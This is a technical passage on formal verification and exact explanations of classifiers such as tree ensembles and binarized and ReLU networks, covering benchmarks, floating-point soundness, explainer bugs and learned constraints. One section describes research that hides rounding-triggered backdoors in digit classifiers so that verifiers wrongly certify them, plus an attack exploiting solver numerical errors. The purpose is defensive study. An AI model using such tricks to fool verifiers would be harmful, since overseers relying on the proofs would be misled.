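These results cover only shallow trees. XGBoost limits trees to a depth of 6 by default, so many of the boosted models in use are shallow. Scikit-learn's random forests have no default depth limit, and their trees can grow until every leaf contains a single class. The experiments therefore don't show whether a solver could explain a forest trained with scikit-learn's default settings.

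### Binarized networks

The first exact SAT encoding of binarized networks dates from 2018. Its developers tested it on digit classifiers with 784 pixels and four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. The average formula had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, which is far more than for any of the forests above. They asked whether changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1, 3 or 5 levels could change the class, and gave each method 300 seconds per image. One set of images showed plain digits, and another showed digits in front of photographs. The table gives the number of images, out of 200, for which each method found an answer:

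| Largest change per pixel | Plain digits: SAT | Integer programming | Digits on photographs: SAT | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 180 | 130 | 191 | 143 |
| 3 levels | 187 | 148 | 107 | 67 |
| 5 levels | 191 | 165 | 104 | 70 |

Solving a case means finding either a proof of robustness or a counterexample, so the number of solved cases doesn't measure how robust the networks are. For the photographs, the SAT method solved 191 cases at one level and proved robustness in 138 of them. At five levels, it solved 104 cases and proved robustness in only three.

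In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adapted the solver to these networks. The 2018 method translates each neuron's count into clauses, which takes roughly 5,000 auxiliary variables for a neuron that needs 51 agreements out of 100. Jia and Rinard's solver, MiniSatCS, instead keeps two counters per neuron, one for inputs known to agree and one for inputs known to disagree. It sets the neuron's output to 1 after 51 agreements and to 0 after 50 disagreements. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the same solver and ordinary clauses.

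### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Jia and Rinard gained even more by changing how they trained the networks. A weight of zero removes an input from a neuron's count, so networks with many zero weights are easier to verify. The usual training method sets all weights below a threshold to zero. In a small convolutional network that classifies digits, this removed 81% of the weights overall but only 16% of those in the first layer. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each remaining weight in that layer appears in many constraints.

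An alternative method, BinMask, learns which weights to remove separately from the weights' signs. It removed 84% of the weights overall and 91% of those in the first layer. The average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

For a larger network, they also penalized high thresholds in the neurons' counts. If a neuron allows at most three active inputs, a solver can determine its output as soon as it finds a fourth, but with a threshold of 150 this can take much longer. The penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. The 2,443-second average includes cases that reached the one-hour limit. Accuracy on digits dropped from 98.9% to 96.3%.

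The same penalty reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy there fell from 53.9% to 35.2%, although the network became easier to verify.

Jia and Rinard compared their networks with published results for real-valued ReLU networks of the same architecture. The developers of those networks had also trained them for easy verification, by encouraging neurons to stay active or inactive when the input changes slightly. Proved accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the class. The largest change per pixel is a fraction of the full brightness range, and the solver had 120 seconds per image:

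| Images, largest change | Binarized: accuracy | Proved accuracy | Time (s) | Real-valued: accuracy | Proved accuracy | Time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 | 0% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 | 24.1% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 | 9.6% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 | 5.4% |

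The times include building the formula. For the real-valued networks, this took more than 80% of the total because the encoder has to compute bounds for each image. The binarized networks had no timeouts. For digits, this architecture has about 48,000 hidden neurons, so training extended exact verification to networks far larger than the 500-neuron ones of 2018.

Jia and Rinard call the proved accuracy comparable in most cases, but the binarized network is 11 percentage points behind on CIFAR10 with the smaller change. Its lead in the second row is partly due to timeouts on the real-valued network, since a smaller real-valued network with few timeouts reached 80.7% on the same task.

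Kim and Luedtke instead improved the solver's constraints for networks without such special training. Their nine classifiers of digits had 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons, and each check could take an hour on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. Fixing neurons and adding inequalities for pairs of neurons reduced the average verification time from 212 to 25 seconds.

They also measured how much total change across all pixels of an image each method could prove harmless, where one unit is a single pixel going from black to white. For the largest network, the average rose from 0.64 units with a separate problem for each rival class to 3.88 with all their improvements. For the smallest network, every method reached 7.23.

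With a limit on each pixel instead, the best average for a network with 400 hidden neurons was 0.032 of the brightness range. Jia and Rinard proved their digit networks robust on most test images at 0.3, about ten times as much. The difference may come from the training rather than the solver, because a network without robust training may misclassify images at larger changes, and no solver can then prove that it classifies them correctly.

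### Exact explanations of ReLU networks

Ignatiev and colleagues published the first experiments on exact AXps for neural networks in 2019. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and their 12 datasets had 9 to 32 features. They used a laptop with 8 GB of memory and allowed 1,800 seconds to explain all the instances in a dataset. The MILP solver finished all 12 datasets, with averages of 0.06 to 0.85 seconds per explanation, and the SMT solver finished 11. When they asked for smallest AXps, the MILP solver finished nine datasets and the SMT solver finished seven.

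Smallest AXps brought little benefit for the extra time. They contained 53% of the features on average, compared with 60% for ordinary AXps.

Explanations were slow to compute even for small networks when there were many features. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart, with 784 pixels and at most 20 hidden neurons, computing one AXp took 53 seconds on average. The deletion algorithm makes one solver call for each pixel, so each call took only about 0.07 seconds. The AXps contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. The SMT solver did not find a single AXp within an hour, and neither solver found a smallest one.

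Marques-Silva judges that the computation of plain AXps for neural networks has not visibly improved since 2019. The 2025 comparison of two ReLU encodings fits this judgement, because its main experiment still used only 40 hidden neurons and at most 32 features.

In September 2026 Kolárik and colleagues explained much deeper networks, with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons. They run the network on the given input and record which neurons are active. One version of their method then fixes every neuron in its recorded state. This leaves a linear function, so the solver no longer has to branch on the neurons. The explanation must then include the condition that each neuron stays in that state.

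Their small example network predicts class 1 when ReLU(2x1 + x3) ≥ 4 · ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3). For the input (1,1,3), the first neuron is active (2x1 + x3 > 0) and the second is inactive (x2 ≤ x1 + x3). The network predicts class 1 whenever both conditions hold, so they are a valid explanation on their own. They cover about 83% of all inputs, compared with 50% for the relation x1 + x3 ≥ 4.

A second version leaves all neurons free but tells the solver to try the recorded states first. A third version finds a similar input with a different class and frees only the neurons whose states differ between the two inputs.

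| Data | Inputs | Hidden layers | Time limit per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk, obesity | 13 and 15 | 1 to 8 | 5 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 1 to 14 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 1 to 14 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 3,072 | 1 to 14 | 15 minutes |

Kolárik and colleagues explained 100 instances for each network on a server with 256 GB of memory. Without the new techniques, the solver never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Fixing all neurons was fastest on the medical data and the traffic signs, but it timed out on the deeper networks for digits and CIFAR10. The third version was usually the fastest or second fastest. The reported averages count each timeout as twice the time limit, so they don't directly show what share of the explanations finished.

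These results are compatible with Marques-Silva's judgement, because the explanations are of a different kind from AXps. To find an AXp, the solver must check what happens when some features vary over their whole range, which can switch many neurons. Fixing the neurons avoids this search. The resulting formula describes a region around the input and can take up hundreds of megabytes, whereas an AXp is a list of features.

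### Explanations that hold near the input

Distance-restricted AXps use a weaker definition of sufficiency. For an input v with class c and a distance ε, a set S of features is sufficient if

for every input x within distance ε of v: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The approved applicant (1,1,1) has a job, little debt and a guarantor. If distance is the number of changed features, the only AXp at distance 1 is the empty set, because no single change leads to rejection. At distance 2, the AXps are the ordinary ones, {3} and {1,2}. The empty set is an AXp exactly when the prediction is robust within the chosen distance, so programs that verify robustness can also compute these explanations.

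Limiting the distance from the original input can make the solver's task much easier, because few neurons can switch when the input changes only slightly. But the explanation then depends on the chosen distance and isn't guaranteed to hold beyond it. An empty explanation shows that the prediction is stable within that distance, but it doesn't explain why the model made that prediction.

VeriX, a tool from 2023, computes such explanations by letting each feature outside the set vary by a chosen percentage of its range. Kolárik and colleagues compared it with their own method at 0.5%, 5% and 100%. On the heart-attack data, the explanations at 5% covered only small rectangles of the input space. VeriX was faster at larger percentages. One likely reason is that letting features vary more makes counterexamples easier to find, and a counterexample settles a check without a proof.

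At 100% the features can take any value, so VeriX searches for an ordinary AXp. At this setting it failed on most image networks with 200 neurons per layer but performed well on the medical ones. This suggests that ordinary AXps are now feasible for larger networks than in 2019 if there are only about a dozen features. The evidence is limited because VeriX's faster mode uses an incomplete verifier, which can leave unnecessary features in the explanation.

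### Bounds and abstraction

Bound propagation proves properties without solving an optimization problem for each neuron. It encloses every neuron's output between two linear functions and substitutes these into the next layer. Consider again the two neurons with sums v = 2x1 − 3x2 + 1 and w = 3x2 − 2x1, which both range from −2 to 3. Their outputs are at most 0.6v + 1.2 and 0.6w + 1.2. A neuron that adds the two outputs and subtracts 4 therefore has a sum of at most

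0.6(v + w) + 2.4 − 4 = −1,

because v + w is always 1. Interval arithmetic gave a limit of 2 for this sum, while linear programming also gave −1. Bound propagation reaches the same value with a few additions and multiplications, which graphics processors can do for many neurons at once.

If the bounds rule out every rival class, they prove the prediction robust. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases, as a MILP solver does, and computes tighter bounds for each.

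Abstraction replaces the network with a smaller one, for example by merging similar neurons. The smaller network's range of possible outputs includes everything the original can produce, so a proof for it also holds for the original, but a counterexample may not. If a counterexample fails on the original, the program undoes some of the merging and tries again. A 2025 method uses abstraction to speed up the checks behind explanations, but Kolárik and colleagues point out that it remains sensitive to the number of features.

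The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers each year on a common set of questions about whether a network satisfies a given property, with a time limit for each question. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with case splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2024. The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The questions about VGG-16 covered changes ranging from a single pixel to slight changes in every pixel. VGG-16 is hundreds of times larger than the networks for which exact explanations have been computed, but each question concerns only inputs close to one image.

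### The gap to language models

The largest 50-neuron networks that Kolárik and colleagues explained have about 189,000 parameters. The language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and some openly available models now have about a trillion, over five million times as many as the explained networks.

Language models also use operations that the linear constraints for ReLU networks cannot describe exactly. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other and use exponentials. A verifier can put upper and lower bounds on these operations, but the bounds tend to loosen with every layer.

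A language model's inputs are a further obstacle. A prompt can have any length, unlike a table, which has a fixed number of features. Replacing one word with "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a small change to a pixel usually leaves an image's meaning intact. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), a 1,000-token prompt has about 50 million variants that differ in a single token. An AXp would have to list tokens that guarantee the answer whatever the other tokens are, even in combinations that make no sense.

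## When does a proof about the formula fail to hold for the classifier in use?

A solver proves a statement about a formula, but applicants get their decisions from a running program. The statement holds for the program only if both give the same class for every input that can occur. The software that produced the proof must also be free of errors that affect the result.

### Rounded arithmetic

Formulas for neural networks and boosted trees usually describe arithmetic with exact real numbers. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. Single precision (32 bits) cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so a program rounds this sum to 2²⁴ and computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0. The same calculation in double precision (64 bits) gives 1.

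The order of the additions matters too. In single precision, working from left to right, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, but 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In a neural network, the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it may vary from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers round their bounds outwards so that they always contain the exact result, but these bounds may not contain the deployed network's rounded result.

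For example, suppose a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in single precision from left to right. Every step is exact, so the verifier's lower and upper bounds are both 2. If the deployed program adds the 1s to 2²⁴ one at a time, rounding removes each of them, and the result is 0, outside those bounds.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues hid such sums in a network that classifies handwritten digits. An unexpected result activates a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of one version, whose backdoor responds to the order of additions, in two software libraries:

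| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They then ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 test images for each version of the network. All ten detected the backdoor in the table. Six missed a harder one, and all ten missed the hardest, which adds 512 ones, a very large number and that number's negative. The hardest backdoor never became active in the table's eight environments, so it may matter little in practice. But all ten set-ups also missed a backdoor that responds to numerical precision. Nine used 64-bit arithmetic and declared at least some images safe for a network whose accuracy falls to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

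These networks were built to fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. The experiment matters most when a supplier has a motive to deceive the verifier. Szász and colleagues also cite a study that found that reordering the operations alone can create misclassified inputs.

MILP solvers can introduce numerical errors of their own because they accept small violations of their constraints. Consider the big-M constraint from the first section, petal length ≤ 2.45 + M(1 − z), with M = 1,000,000. If the solver accepts z = 0.99999 as 1, the limit becomes 12.45 instead of 2.45. This error only adds wrong solutions, but numerical errors can also make a solver miss real counterexamples. An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues exploited such errors. It misled three of the eight set-ups for which Szász and colleagues report a result, all of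 which use optimization.

As a remedy, Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a deterministic environment and having the verifier use exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, but they do not provide such a verifier. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, is an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit.

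Binarized networks largely avoid the rounding problem. Their neurons add whole numbers, and single precision represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so the order of additions makes no difference.

For boosted trees, a proof can allow for rounding error by showing that the predicted class leads by a large enough margin. When a program adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 100 leaf scores between −1 and 1, this is less than 0.0006. If the predicted class's exact score is more than 0.0012 above every other class's, rounding cannot change the prediction. The Iris model adds only two scores per class, and setosa's lead of at least 0.08159 is far larger than any rounding error.

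### The formula describes a different classifier

A formula can also misrepresent how the program makes its decisions. For example, the encoder may use "less than" where the library uses "at most", or count votes where scikit-learn averages probabilities.

Users therefore need to check which rule their tool uses to combine the trees' outputs. PyXAI, a library for explaining tree-based models, lists scikit-learn's random forests as supported. But its developers describe a tie as an equal number of trees on each side, as in majority voting. If PyXAI counts votes and scikit-learn averages probabilities, PyXAI may explain a prediction that the deployed forest doesn't make.

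Preprocessing can also cause mismatches, because a formula often starts from features that a program has already transformed. Suppose a lender's program subtracts the average income, 40,000, from each applicant's income and divides by 20,000, and the model approves applicants with a result of at least 0.5. A solver can prove that an income of 52,000 guarantees approval, since it gives 0.6. If the deployed program later updates the average to 44,000, the same income gives 0.4 and the model rejects the applicant. Including the preprocessing in the formula helps only if the deployed program uses the same constants.

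Missing values can cause similar errors. At each test, XGBoost sends inputs that lack the value down a default branch. A flower without a recorded petal length might therefore follow the branch for "under 2.45" in one tree and the branch for "at least 4.75" in another. The ordering constraints exclude this combination, so a proof from the formula doesn't apply to flowers with missing measurements.

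We can look for such mismatches by running the program on many inputs and comparing its answers with the formula's. For each input, we fix the feature values and use the solver to check that the formula has a solution with the program's class and none with a different class. This also reveals lost solutions, such as those that the mistaken clause (¬x3) removes from the loan encoding. Random inputs will rarely produce a tie or a value exactly on a threshold, so the test should include such cases deliberately.

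### Bugs in the explainer

Even if the formula is right, the program that computes explanations may contain errors. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say that their library ensures explanations are faithful by deriving them from the model itself. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* by comparing PyXAI's explanations of random forests and boosted trees with the formal definitions. They reported different kinds of error separately. An abductive explanation can fail to guarantee the prediction, or it can guarantee it but include an unnecessary feature. A contrastive explanation can also include more features than necessary.

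PyXAI's developers confirmed in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* that the library handled ties incorrectly in forests with two classes, which made some explanations wrong. They said such cases were infrequent, and they have fixed the bug.

An explainer that uses the wrong tie rule can give a false guarantee. Suppose a forest has four trees and predicts "no" in a tie. If the explainer treats a tie as "yes", it will accept a set of features that secures only two "yes" votes as enough to guarantee a "yes" prediction. The other two trees may both vote "no", and the forest then predicts "no".

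The developers attribute the superfluous features, a much more common problem, to a difference in definitions. Their example is a forest with two features, a numeric A and a yes/no B. It predicts "positive" if A is over 5 and at most 30, or if A is over 5 and B is false. For an input with A = 25 and B false, the usual definition gives one AXp, {A}, because A = 25 guarantees the class whatever B is.

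PyXAI instead builds explanations from the conditions in the trees, and it finds two for this input:

- A is over 5 and at most 30;
- A is over 5 and B is false.

By the usual definition, the second explanation is not minimal, because it uses both features when A alone is enough. But it covers inputs that "A = 25" does not, such as A = 40 with B false. Neither explanation is more general than the other, so this case is not a bug by PyXAI's definition.

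The defence is weaker for some contrastive explanations that were plainly wrong. According to PyXAI, these errors disappear when the tool uses a "domain theory", a set of rules about how the conditions are connected, such as the ordering constraints for petal length. So the algorithm may be correct as designed, but a user who leaves out the rules still gets a wrong explanation.

### Checking the results

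Marques-Silva notes that formal guarantees matter only if someone can check the explainers for bugs. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) similarly lists certifying the computed results as a requirement for trustworthy explanations.

A second program can check a single explanation without repeating the search. For an AXp with k features, it needs k + 1 solver calls, one to confirm that the set is sufficient and one per feature to confirm that the feature is necessary. For the explanation {2,3} of the rejected loan applicant (1,0,0), this takes three calls. The check is more convincing if the second program uses a separately written encoding, since otherwise both programs may contain the same mistake.

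Some answers to these calls are easier to verify than others. A claim that a feature is necessary comes with a counterexample that we can run through the deployed classifier, but a claim that the set is sufficient rests on the solver's answer that no solution exists, which gives us no input to run.

Many SAT solvers can therefore produce a proof of such an answer. The proof is a list of clauses, each of which follows from the earlier ones by a simple rule, and the list ends in a contradiction. To show that debts and the lack of a guarantor force rejection, the solver starts from the six clauses of the loan encoding together with (¬x2), (¬x3) and (y). The proof then takes three steps:

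| Derived clause | Why it follows |
|---|---|
| (¬a) | (¬a ∨ x2) and (¬x2) |
| (¬y) | (¬y ∨ a ∨ x3), (¬a) and (¬x3) |
| contradiction | (¬y) and (y) |

Real proofs can have millions of steps, but the checker only has to verify each one, so it can be far simpler than the solver. Users then don't have to trust the solver's code, but they still have to trust the encoding.

Developers can also test solvers by fuzzing, which means running them on many random formulas to find inconsistent answers. Paxian and Biere (2026) explain that shrinking a formula on which a solver fails helps developers find the cause of the failure. Fuzzing cannot show that a solver is free of bugs.

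A certified explainer goes further, because its developers use a proof assistant to prove that the algorithm always returns a correct explanation. Marques-Silva mentions only limited work of this kind. Explainers for monotone classifiers have less code to certify because they can run the model instead of calling a solver. But the proof assumes that the model is monotone, which has to be established separately.

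### Inputs that cannot occur

The encodings so far mostly treat features as independent, apart from rules such as the exactly-one constraint for colours, but real features often depend on each other. Suppose nobody will guarantee a loan for an applicant with debts, so x3 = 1 never occurs with x2 = 0. We can add this rule to the loan encoding as the clause (x2 ∨ ¬x3), which removes the inputs (0,0,1) and (1,0,1).

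The AXp for the rejected applicant (1,0,0) then shrinks from {2,3} to {2}. The only remaining inputs with debts are (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), and the model rejects both, so debts alone guarantee rejection.

The constraint also removes {3}, finding a guarantor, from the CXps, because its only witness was the impossible input (1,0,1). Without the constraint, the explainer would have returned {3}, which is useless advice for this applicant.

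In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin define an explanation as a sufficient set of feature values, meaning that every input that has those values and satisfies the constraints gets the predicted class. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under the constraints, so true constraints can shorten an explanation but never force a longer one.

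They also show that this definition can produce explanations unrelated to how the classifier works. Suppose a simpler model approves everyone with little debt. Under the constraint, every applicant with a guarantor has little debt, so "has a guarantor" guarantees approval and counts as an AXp, even though the model doesn't use that feature. Gender could also appear in an explanation of a model that doesn't use it, if some value of a feature the model does use occurs only among women. A test for whether any AXp contains gender would then be misleading.

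Cooper and Amgoud keep an explanation only if no other sufficient set strictly covers it. This rule removes "has a guarantor" here, because "little debt" covers everyone with a guarantor and other people too.

### What constraints cost

For a model that already needs a solver, adding constraints to the definition of an AXp adds little computation. The deletion algorithm makes the same number of calls, each with some extra clauses, and the constraints can even make a call faster by ruling out inputs. But they can remove the computational advantage of simple models. In a decision tree, finding an input that reaches a given leaf is easy when the features are independent. With arbitrary clauses between the features, finding a possible input is itself a SAT problem.

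Applying Cooper and Amgoud's rule takes more computation. Testing whether a sufficient set satisfies the rule is Π₂ᵖ-complete, where Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for questions that begin with "for all". With n features, finding one explanation takes up to n such tests, and removing its superfluous features takes another 2n SAT calls. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the related problem of explanations with guarantees about a given distribution of inputs.

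Checking only a sample of inputs takes much less computation. With m sampled inputs and n features, finding an AXp takes time on the order of mn², and finding one of Cooper and Amgoud's explanations takes time on the order of m²n². For 10,000 inputs and 20 features, these are about 4 million and 40 billion steps. The method also works when nobody can write the classifier as a formula.

However, an explanation derived from a sample can be false for inputs outside it. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier gives class 1 if the first two of four features are both 1 or the last two are. In a sample of six inputs, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, so a first feature of 1 seems to guarantee class 1. But the classifier gives the input (1,0,0,0) class 0.

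Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal "because it feeds its young with milk" and an eagle as a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". Both explanations may hold for every animal in the sample, but they cannot both hold for a platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young with milk.

### When a learned constraint is false

Some constraints follow from definitions, experts can supply others, and programs can learn them from data. In *Eliminating the Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2023), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues extract such constraints as background knowledge for explanations. Cooper and Amgoud propose learning only constraints that involve few features, to keep the task feasible.

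A combination that is missing from the data may be rare rather than impossible. If 0.3% of applicants have both debts and a guarantor, a random sample of 1,000 applicants has about a 5% chance of containing none. From such a sample, a program could learn the clause (x2 ∨ ¬x3), and the explainer would report that every applicant with debts is rejected. But among a million applicants, about 3,000 would have both debts and a guarantor, and the model would approve all of them.

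The risk grows with the number of possible rules. Twenty yes/no features have 760 combinations of two values. If 100 of these combinations each describe 0.3% of applicants, about five will be missing from the sample by chance, and each will produce a false rule.

A false constraint removes real inputs from the formula, so it is more dangerous than a missing one, which only leaves impossible inputs in. A constraint can also become false over time, for instance if another bank starts to guarantee loans for people with debts.

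One safeguard is to compute each explanation with and without the learned constraints. If the result is the same, it doesn't depend on them. If it differs, the explanation can include the condition, as in "debts guarantee rejection, provided that nobody with debts has a guarantor". The deployed program can also check each new input against the constraints and warn when the input violates one, because explanations that depend on that constraint may then be wrong.

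### A correct explanation of a wrong model

A valid explanation describes what the model does, even if the model is wrong about the world. PyXAI's developers illustrate this by having the earlier forest decide whether a patient can receive a medication, where A is the patient's age and B is whether the patient has had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the AXp is "the patient is 25", which a doctor might accept without hesitation.

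The more general explanation, "over 5 and at most 30", shows that the model would also give the medication to a six-year-old. If the doctor knows that children must not take it, the model is wrong even though the explanation describes it correctly. PyXAI recommends correcting the model in such cases and provides a method called rectification. Even with the rule for children corrected, showing that the medication is safe for the 25-year-old would require evidence from patients.
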